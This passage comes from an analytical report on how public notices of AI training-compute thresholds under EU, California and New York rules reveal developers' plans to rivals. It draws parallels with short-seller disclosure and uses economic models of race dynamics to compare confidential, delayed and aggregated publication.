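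OpenAI was also responding with a finished tool, so it could move agents from one problem to another within hours, and it published the outcome within a week. A company that wanted to answer a rival's training run with a larger one would need to find the chips and plan for months. The episode shows that at least one leading developer watches its competitors closely and will redirect a lot of computing because of a rumour, but not that it would start training a new model for the same reason. It also provides no evidence about safety work, since OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards throughout.

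#### Telling a reaction from a plan

The announcement of Claude Mythos shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a rival is racing to catch up. A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security experts access to its cyber tools. The programme had been running since February, so the expansion may not have been a response. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

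A rival's move counts as pursuit only if it differs from what the rival would have done anyway. Ding suggests comparing the dates of a company's actions with the computing and release schedules it had before the warning, and leaving out steps that only help defenders. Outsiders rarely have those schedules. Leading developers release a model about every seven weeks, so some release will follow almost any warning within a few weeks, even if the two are unrelated. Cases in which a company heard of a rival's progress and did nothing, or quietly cancelled a project, are much less likely to become public.

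## Do developers change their behaviour to avoid being seen crossing?

Nobody has shown that AI developers keep their training compute just below a threshold to avoid being seen crossing it, and outside estimates are too imprecise to settle whether they do. Many investors who bet against European companies do something similar, keeping their bets just below the size at which the regulator would publish them. Developers have become more secretive about compute, but the thresholds are probably not the main reason.

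### How a public threshold changes what it measures

Suppose a developer wants to train its next model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but doesn't want rivals to know that it has passed 10^26. It could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and give up less than a fifth of the compute, which may be worth it. A developer that wants 10^27 would have to give up nine-tenths, so it will cross and put up with the attention. If crossing a threshold brings unwelcome publicity, there will be fewer runs just above it and more just below, a pattern economists call bunching.

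Other developers want rivals to notice when they cross a threshold. A crossing can impress customers and investors, and in Gill's model of a patent contest, the leader sometimes publishes results to persuade a rival to quit. Such a developer might extend a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP past 10^26 and then announce it. According to Epoch AI, the start-up Inflection gave the training compute of its Inflection-2 model, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, in its 2023 launch announcement. The AI Act was not yet law, so Inflection had reasons other than the Act to publish the figure.

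Both motives change what a rival should infer. The table adds two kinds of developer to the earlier example, in which the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the central estimate before any notice is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. One avoids notices by stopping just below the threshold whenever it would otherwise have used between 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The other seeks notices by extending any run that would have used between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP just enough to cross the threshold.

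| | Ignores the threshold | Avoids notices | Seeks notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a notice | 34% | 23% | 46% |
| Central estimate after a notice | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Central estimate after silence | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

A notice from a developer that tries to avoid giving one is rarer than a notice from a developer that ignores the threshold, and it suggests a larger run. If a developer that avoids notices gives none, there is a 15 per cent chance that it has deliberately stopped just below the threshold. The rival may not know which kind of developer it is watching, but the differences in what it can infer are fairly small. Even if the developer ignores the threshold, the rival's estimate after a notice is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

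A developer can also try to avoid notice without shrinking its training run. It might delay its launch in a jurisdiction whose rules would expose it, or argue to the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. If that argument succeeded, a rival who inferred a small training run from the model's absence from the public list would be wrong. Developers can also deliberately keep a model's compute under a threshold, since compute is only one of the things that determine capability, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

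### What short sellers do

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. Since November 2012, EU rules have required investors to tell the national regulator when their net short position in a company reaches 0.2 per cent of its shares, a figure since lowered to 0.1. At 0.5 per cent, the position's size and the investor's name become public by the next trading day. *Power tussle hedge fund activists and short sellers* (2026) points out that competitors can therefore see which sophisticated investors are betting against a company.

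Regulators hold records from both sides of the public threshold, so researchers can see what investors do just before they reach it. *Flying under the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021) uses the German regulator's records and finds that positions accumulate just below 0.5 per cent. The figures here come from the paper's October 2016 version, which covers November 2012 to March 2015.

Small positions are more common than large ones, so a simple count can't show whether investors are avoiding the threshold. Jank and colleagues therefore separated positions at their highest level to date from those that had fallen back from an earlier peak. An investor reaching 0.45 per cent for the first time can still keep its position secret, while one that has come back down to 0.45 from above 0.5 has already had to disclose its position. Positions at their highest level to date spent 17.0 per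 cent of their days between 0.4 and 0.5 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for those that had fallen back.

Investors approaching the threshold for the first time also waited longer and were less likely to go further. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found the same hesitation across 19 countries in its *Report on Trends, Risks and Vulnerabilities* (2018), which used 210,341 position reports from 2013 to 2016.

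| | 0.3 to 0.4% | 0.4 to 0.5%, just below the threshold | 0.5 to 0.6%, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next change is an increase: Germany, positions at their highest so far | 42% | 34% | 51% |
| Next change is an increase: EU, all positions | 40% | 36% | 44% |
| Average stay: Germany, positions at their highest so far | 21 trading days | 26 trading days | 17 trading days |
| Average stay: EU, positions at their highest so far | 30 days | 35 days | 25 days |

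ESMA saw no obvious pile-up in a simple count, even with narrower ranges, so the effect is easy to miss without data on how each position changed. ESMA's sample also includes German shares, so it is only partly independent confirmation. *Market Impact of Short Sale Position Disclosures* (Lunde, Jensen and colleagues, 2021), commissioned by the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, found signs of the same avoidance in Danish data.

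In both the German and the EU data, investors no longer hesitated to cross the threshold in a share once they had publicly disclosed a short position in it. Some investors also seem to avoid crossing as a lasting policy. In Germany, 16 per cent of short sellers never took a position beyond the range just below the threshold, while only 5 per cent had their largest position in the range just above it.

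These secretive investors also seem to be better informed. Among positions that never became public, the shares they shorted returned 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points a day less than those shorted by other investors. In the published version, Jank and colleagues conclude that secretive investors want to stop competitors from reverse-engineering profitable strategies. They found no evidence that investors feared a short squeeze, in which other traders push up the price to force short sellers to buy back. Lunde and colleagues, however, list this fear among the likely reasons. Ding similarly found that advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often than others.

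#### After the first public notice

One public notice tends to be followed by more. ESMA found that the odds of a position report being public were about six times higher if another public notice on the same share had appeared in the previous week. Lunde and colleagues estimated that a public notice in the previous four days raised the probability of a new one by about 12 percentage points.

This could be copying, or investors could be reacting to the same news. In ESMA's data, only about half of the public notices in the four weeks after a disclosure came from a different investor. *Revealing Shorts* (Jones, Reed and Waller, 2016) found that one disclosure was likely to lead to others, but that total short selling did not rise afterwards. ESMA suggests that investors may also worry less about secrecy once a competitor has disclosed a position. If AI developers feel the same way, the first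 to approach a new public threshold has the strongest reason to stay below it.

#### Investors who want attention

Some short sellers publicise their bets. Chen (2023), in *See it, Say it, Shorted*, found 58 such announcements by 27 hedge funds in data covering 7,642 pairings of a fund with a company it had shorted. The funds that made announcements were typically small and young. In Chen's model, a small fund may run out of money before the price falls, so it shares what it knows in the hope that a larger fund will join in. The larger funds save themselves the research by waiting.

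Share prices fell by about 6 per cent on the day of an announcement but reacted only weakly to compulsory notices. The announcements included reasons, such as alleged accounting fraud, so they gave other investors more information to act on. For AI, this suggests that a newcomer in need of funding has more reason than OpenAI to advertise a crossing, and that rivals will learn most from any evidence the newcomer publishes with its announcement.

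### Where the parallel breaks down

An investor can adjust a short position every day to keep it at 0.49 per cent, but a developer has to choose the size of a training run months in advance. It can end the run early, but it can't keep adjusting the total. The EU also counts later training towards the total, so a model that finishes pre-training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can have very little further training before it crosses the threshold. A developer trying to stay below the threshold would sensibly leave a margin. Models from such developers could therefore be scattered some way below 10^25 FLOP, which would be much harder to spot than a cluster just beneath it.

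Staying below a fixed threshold also puts a developer at a greater disadvantage every year. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a leading developer that kept its largest run at 10^26 FLOP for a year would be using a fifth of the compute of a competitor that had kept pace. Short sellers face no such pressure. Avoidance therefore makes most sense for developers well behind the frontier, which may not need a larger run anyway.

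The main change for a short seller at 0.5 per cent is also publicity, because the regulator has known about the position since it was much smaller. A developer that crosses an AI threshold takes on safety duties as well, so a company that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may just want to avoid the paperwork rather than publicity. Avoiding paperwork is the more likely motive in the EU, because rivals wouldn't see the filing there.

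In California, a large developer that has published its framework could avoid a transparency report by keeping its next model below 10^26 operations, but rivals would already know that the law covers it. Its position is much like that of an investor that has already disclosed a stake in a company. Any avoidance to preserve secrecy should therefore come mainly from companies approaching the threshold for the first time.

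### Is anything similar happening in AI?

#### Clustering below the thresholds

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list can't show whether models bunch just below 10^25 FLOP, because it includes only models thought to be at or above that threshold. Six of them have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly too high for a developer trying to avoid the EU's rules. Developers' duty to notify the EU hadn't begun when Epoch AI compiled the list, so they had less reason to avoid the threshold than they do now.

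One of the six, Inflection-2.5, could easily have been on the other side. Inflection said that the model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. The assumption is reasonable, but a researcher looking for bunching would get a different answer without it.

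The estimates don't cluster just below 10^26 either. The list has none between 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, and 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4. Both estimates are very uncertain, so the gap may not be real.

Estimation error could easily hide avoidance. Suppose ten developers deliberately stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10^25, and another 30 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26. With exact figures, a researcher would find 11 or 12 models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, compared with one or two if nobody were avoiding the threshold. Now suppose each estimate has a 90 per cent interval of a factor of three either way, Epoch AI's standard for "Confident". Only 13 per cent of the ten avoiders would then appear in that range, and 44 per cent would appear to have crossed the threshold. The researcher would find about three models in the range, but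 there would be nearly a one in five chance of finding at least three even without avoidance. By contrast, Jank and colleagues had more than 250,000 observations, and they knew from the regulator's figures which range each position was in.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to avoid being seen crossing a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5 almost five months before California's law applied, and the gains from extra training on a smaller model explain the drop well enough.

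#### Less disclosure of compute

There is better evidence that companies have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they reveal about their models and business. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the companies included, but most companies scored in both years did worse. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

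AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 2024 index but gave no figure in 2025. The earlier figure was about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold, so AI21 Labs probably wasn't trying to hide a crossing. Wan and colleagues also report that every company in the first index was opaque about computational costs in October 2023, when none of the current thresholds applied. Competition seems a likelier reason for withholding compute figures, since they help rivals work out how a model was made whether or not it crossed a threshold.

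Whatever the reason, this secrecy makes a public notice more valuable to rivals, so a developer that keeps its compute secret has more to lose from one. If the standard deviation of the rival's estimate in the illustration doubled from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude, a notice at 10^26 would raise the rival's central estimate more than eightfold, instead of a little over threefold.

#### Dealings with the EU

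Large companies have also been reluctant to share information with the EU's regulator. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official had found larger providers hesitant, even about the compulsory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules, so some companies may have been putting off the work. The reported complaint wasn't specifically about compute notifications.

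Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any provider has persuaded the Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, because the filings are confidential and there is apparently no public list yet.

Rivals can see that a European launch is late, but they can't readily tell why. The company may lack the chips to serve new customers or be worried about privacy law, and neither reason is related to a compute threshold. Anthropic didn't make Claude Mythos Preview generally available anywhere, so its absence from the European market is not evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the EU's threshold.

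## How can notices inform a regulator while telling rivals less?

A regulator can collect prompt, detailed notices in confidence and publish much less, such as a list of names twice a year or only the total number of notices from the industry. Rivals then learn much less about a developer's schedule. But the public and safety researchers read the same publications, so they learn less too. Secrecy can also make a race harder to stop, because a developer may be willing to slow down only if it can see others doing the same.

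### Confidential, named or counted

As long as a notice stays confidential, rivals learn nothing from it. The EU keeps its notifications confidential, and California does the same with its summaries of internal use. But then the public can't check the regulator's work. Article 52 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, lets the Commission designate a systemic-risk model that it discovers without being notified. Researchers could help by pointing out missing notifications, but they can't see which have been filed. AIAL could count 20 models without a training-content summary only because those summaries are public and include names.

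The regulator could instead publish only the number of notices it receives. California will take a similar approach to safety incidents. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report from January 2027 with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. No law in force requires such a count of threshold crossings. In the EU, a total alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the AI Act calls for a list of models.

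Publishing only the total number of notices protects a developer only if there are many other developers. Suppose three companies can reach a threshold and the regulator reports that it received two notices. A company that sent one of them knows that one of its two competitors sent the other. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP protects developers better, because Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 16 new models above it in each half of 2026.

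### Five notices, published in different ways

In the earlier example, a developer gives notice in months 0, 4, 9, 13 and 18. If the regulator publishes each notice immediately, a rival can expect the next one between months 21 and 24.

Now suppose the regulator publishes lists in months 6, 12, 18 and 24. Each list shows how many notices each developer sent in the previous six months, without dates. The notice from month 18 comes just too late for that month's list. By then the rival has seen one list with two notices from this developer, then two lists with one each. If the rival assumes that the gaps between notices are equal, it can work out that they are between four and six months long.

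| How the regulator publishes | Average gap, as seen in month 18 | Next notice, as seen in month 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once, with names | 3.8 to 5.2 months | Months 21 to 24 |
| Every six months, with names and counts | 4 to 6 months | Months 18 to 24 |
| Every six months, industry total only | Almost no information | Almost no information |

The half-yearly lists hide a regular developer's schedule for only about two years, because rivals can narrow down the gap between notices as the lists accumulate. If the developer's sixth notice comes on schedule, in month 22 or 23, the month-24 list shows two notices, and the rival can work out that the gap is between 4 and 4.8 months. It can then expect the next notice between months 26 and 29, which is about as precise as its forecast would be if notices were published immediately. Real gaps vary, so a careful rival would allow for more error.

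A regulator could hide how many notices each company has given by listing companies without counts. This developer would then appear on every list, whether it had given one notice or two. But the EU's list has to name models, so rivals could count each company's new ones.

Delay alone does little to hide a schedule, because equal delays leave the gaps between notices unchanged. If the regulator published every notice six months late, the rival would by month 18 have seen the notices from months 0, 4 and 9, and could guess that the next two had come at about months 13 and 18. Even if the delays varied randomly up to six months, the rival's estimate of the average gap after five notices would still be within about a month of the truth nine times out of ten.

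Under the half-yearly lists, the public waits an average of 4.4 months to hear of these five notices. The delay hardly matters to someone studying long-term trends, but it matters to a researcher who wants to question a developer before a release. If notices were published only when the model was released, as California's transparency reports are, the public would never hear of a model that stays inside the company, unless the regulator also had to publish after a fixed period, such as a year.

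#### If the regulator publishes only a total

Suppose the other developers together give an average of 15 notices every six months, arriving at random. This developer adds one or two, far less than the usual variation in the total. If a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has stopped giving notices, a low total of 12 should raise that estimate only to 13 per cent, by Bayes' rule. But if the developer's name disappeared from a half-yearly list, the rival would have strong evidence that it had stopped.

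The public can still use the total to see whether the industry is doing more large training runs, but researchers can't use it to check whether a particular company is complying or to match a notice to a model's safety documents.

### What triggers a notice

A rule that requires only one notice per company hides the company's training schedule completely. California's framework comes close to this. New York will use a fixed timetable, requiring large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and renew them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The developer in the example would file in months 0 and 24, whether it had trained one large model in between or five. New York also uses California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the statement would reveal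 little that a Californian framework doesn't.

The public would know which companies the law covers but not which models, so it couldn't tell from the statement whether a company had a new model that needed a fresh safety assessment. The EU regulator gets this information because companies must notify it of each model.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make its own rules, and MultiState adds that it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The large developers will also share the office's costs. A company might learn something about the others from its bill, depending on how the office divides those costs. For example, if seven companies paid equal shares and the office's budget was public, each could work out that there were six others.

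#### Fixed and rising thresholds

All the compute thresholds now in force are fixed, though Taylor Wessing expects the European Commission to amend the EU's criteria as the technology develops (*Obligations on GPAI providers*). If a threshold rose over time, developers would file fewer notices, but rivals would learn more from each one.

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises fivefold a year. If the first of the five runs in the example uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and later runs grow as fast as the threshold, the developer still gives five notices. If every run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it gives two, because its runs from month 9 on fall below the threshold. Rivals could then tell from the number of notices whether the developer was keeping up with the threshold.

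If the threshold stays fixed, the regulator receives a growing number of notices about models that are no longer remarkable, and researchers lose a simple way to identify the most advanced ones.

### Adding a confidential channel

Ding's model of safety warnings also covers a laboratory that can report a danger in confidence. In the numerical example, a public warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points by helping defenders fix flaws. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders and cuts it by 2 points. When laboratories can only warn in public, the rival accelerates after 60.61 per cent of warnings. Adding the confidential channel lowers this to 8.33 per cent and increases the average reduction in accident probability across all projects from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points. However, after a public warning the rival is still 60 per cent sure that the laboratory is advanced,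 the same as without the confidential channel.

The rival pursues less often because advanced laboratories can now report confidentially. A public warning is worth 0.25 units more to a laboratory than a confidential report, but an advanced laboratory loses 3 units if the rival pursues it. With a 60.61 per cent chance of pursuit, an advanced laboratory that went public would expect to lose 1.8 units to pursuit, so it would report confidentially instead.

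If every advanced laboratory reported in confidence, public warnings would come only from less advanced ones. The rival would stop reacting to them, and advanced laboratories could then warn publicly without being pursued. The outcome settles between these extremes, where an advanced laboratory's expected loss from pursuit is 0.25 units. It loses 3 units if pursued, so the pursuit rate must be 0.25 / 3, or 8.33 per cent. About two-thirds of the advanced laboratories that report do so in public and a third in confidence. That mixture keeps the rival's confidence at 60 per cent, where it is indifferent between accelerating and waiting. Less advanced laboratories lose only 1 unit from pursuit, so they keep warning in public.

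The share of laboratories that report what they find also rises, from 18 to 31 per cent among advanced laboratories with dangerous findings and from 28 to 33 per cent among the others.

About four-fifths of the reduction in accidents still comes from public warnings. With the confidential channel, the rival's acceleration cancels only 0.3 of the 3 percentage points that each warning saves, down from 2.4 without it. The table compares the options, using Ding's formulas for the cases without a public channel.

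| Channels available | Laboratories with dangerous findings that report | Pursuit after a public warning | Reduction in accident probability, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public only | 21% | 61% | 0.024 |
| Public and confidential | 32% | 8% | 0.159 |
| Confidential only, reaching fewer defenders | 31% | No public warnings | 0.125 |
| Confidential only, reaching all defenders | 33% | No public warnings | 0.200 |

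In this example, public warnings alone would be safer than confidential reports alone only if each confidential report prevented less than about a seventh of the harm that a public warning prevents, before subtracting any harm from rivals' pursuit.

The result holds only if the rival can still catch up and verifying a confidential report burdens the laboratory no more than verifying a public warning. The laboratory must also benefit nearly as much from reporting confidentially as from going public. If going public were worth over 1.8 units more to the laboratory, nobody would use the confidential channel.

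Finally, the channel must not leak. In the example, only advanced laboratories use it, so a leaked report would prove that the sender was advanced, and the rival would certainly accelerate. If one report in ten leaked, advanced laboratories would trust the channel less, and by the same reasoning pursuit after a public warning would settle at about 18 per cent instead of 8. If more than about half leaked, the channel would no longer help.

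Developers can't choose the channel for a compulsory notice, so this sorting applies better to capability notices under company policies. Keeping a compute notice secret also does less harm, because news that a run has passed 10^26 FLOP gives software makers nothing to fix, whereas they could start fixing flaws when they heard about Claude Mythos.

Ding also suggests requiring laboratories to keep records of their test results with an oversight body or outside evaluator. The regulator could then compare what laboratories found with what they announced, which neither rivals nor the public can do.

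### How confidential notices can get out

Developers can leak their own news, as Anthropic did when drafts about Mythos got out before the announcement. Notifying a regulator adds more people who could leak it. If each of the five notices in the example had a one-in-ten chance of leaking, the chance that at least one got out would be 41 per cent. But one leaked notice would reveal only a single training run, and rivals would need several to work out the schedule.

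California has tried to limit this risk by restricting summaries of internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It has also exempted both the summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. But the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets but may send the reports anyway. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model, so a leaked copy could reveal a model that rivals didn't know about. A federal agency with a copy would need grounds under federal law to withhold it, because the exemption covers only California's records law.

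In the EU, anyone can ask for the Commission's documents under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission can refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. But if an official replied that the notification for a named model was confidential, the applicant would know that the notification existed. To avoid this, the reply would have to neither confirm nor deny that there was one.

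According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, the Commission and EU member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreements that protect it adequately. Regulators must secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. Sharing could help governments respond to a dangerous model, but it also puts copies in more offices, including some in countries with their own AI companies.

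Legal proceedings are a narrower route. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company facing a possible fine can see the European Commission's file after it receives the preliminary findings, and that file might contain a competitor's documents. The company gets versions without business secrets. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the originals, and they may not pass on the contents. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

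### Why rivals may need to see more

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which rivals need to see one another's actions.

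Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either keeps developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the leader has gone. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race can go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone.

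The longer a rival takes to notice that a firm has stopped, the further that firm falls behind while the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes because neither gains by stopping first, though outcomes in which both stop are still possible. With fast detection, both firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may go past the ceiling. As the delay gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

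#### How fast is fast enough?

One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples suggests that detection needn't be very fast to prevent endless racing. In it, the firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year and a race leads to disaster after an average of one year, if the example's unit of time is a year. Endless racing can sustain itself only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, which is far longer than the six months between half-yearly publications.

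A shorter delay would still greatly reduce the risk in this example. If one firm stops and the other takes six months on average to notice, there is a one-in-three chance of disaster before it notices. With an average delay of one month, the chance is 8 per cent. The example assumes a very dangerous technology, so these figures show the direction of the effect and are not estimates for AI.

#### When firms don't trust each other

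Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate trust, they might stop together at the start or race forever. At high trust, two firms that are willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also means that each side loses less by continuing to race until it has proof that the other has stopped, which can undermine an agreement to stop at the same time.

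In their example, each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Slow detection has this advantage over the middle range only when each firm puts the chance at roughly 7 to 12 per cent. A firm that puts it higher has no such reason to prefer slow detection.

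#### Seeing a rival stop is different from seeing it cross

The firms in this model can see when another firm stops. A threshold notice shows that a developer has gone ahead or plans to, and rivals can infer a stop only when later notices do not appear.

Suppose the developer in the example gives up large training runs after its notice in month 18. If the regulator publishes notices immediately, a rival would be almost sure of this by month 27. If it publishes half-yearly lists, the month-24 list still includes the month-18 notice, so the first list without the developer comes out in month 30. If it publishes only an industry total, the rival might never find out. Publishing crossings quickly therefore helps rivals recognise a stop, but only slowly and indirectly.

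Fudenberg and Koh's results thus support publicising stops more than publicising crossings. Ding's results support keeping quiet about progress when a rival could still catch up. A regulator could follow both by keeping notices of crossings confidential and, when a developer asks, promptly confirming that the developer has cancelled a large run. The confirmation would reveal that the run had existed, but a developer that wanted others to stop might accept this. If crossings were kept secret, however, rivals might imagine a larger lead than the real one, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles.

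None of the laws covered here provides for such a confirmation. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, rivals had no independent confirmation. A regulator that can't check a reported compute figure by technical means would struggle to show that the computing had stopped. The developer could also start again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, but note that if it isn't, the threat of resuming could either persuade both firms to stop earlier or keep them racing past the ceiling.
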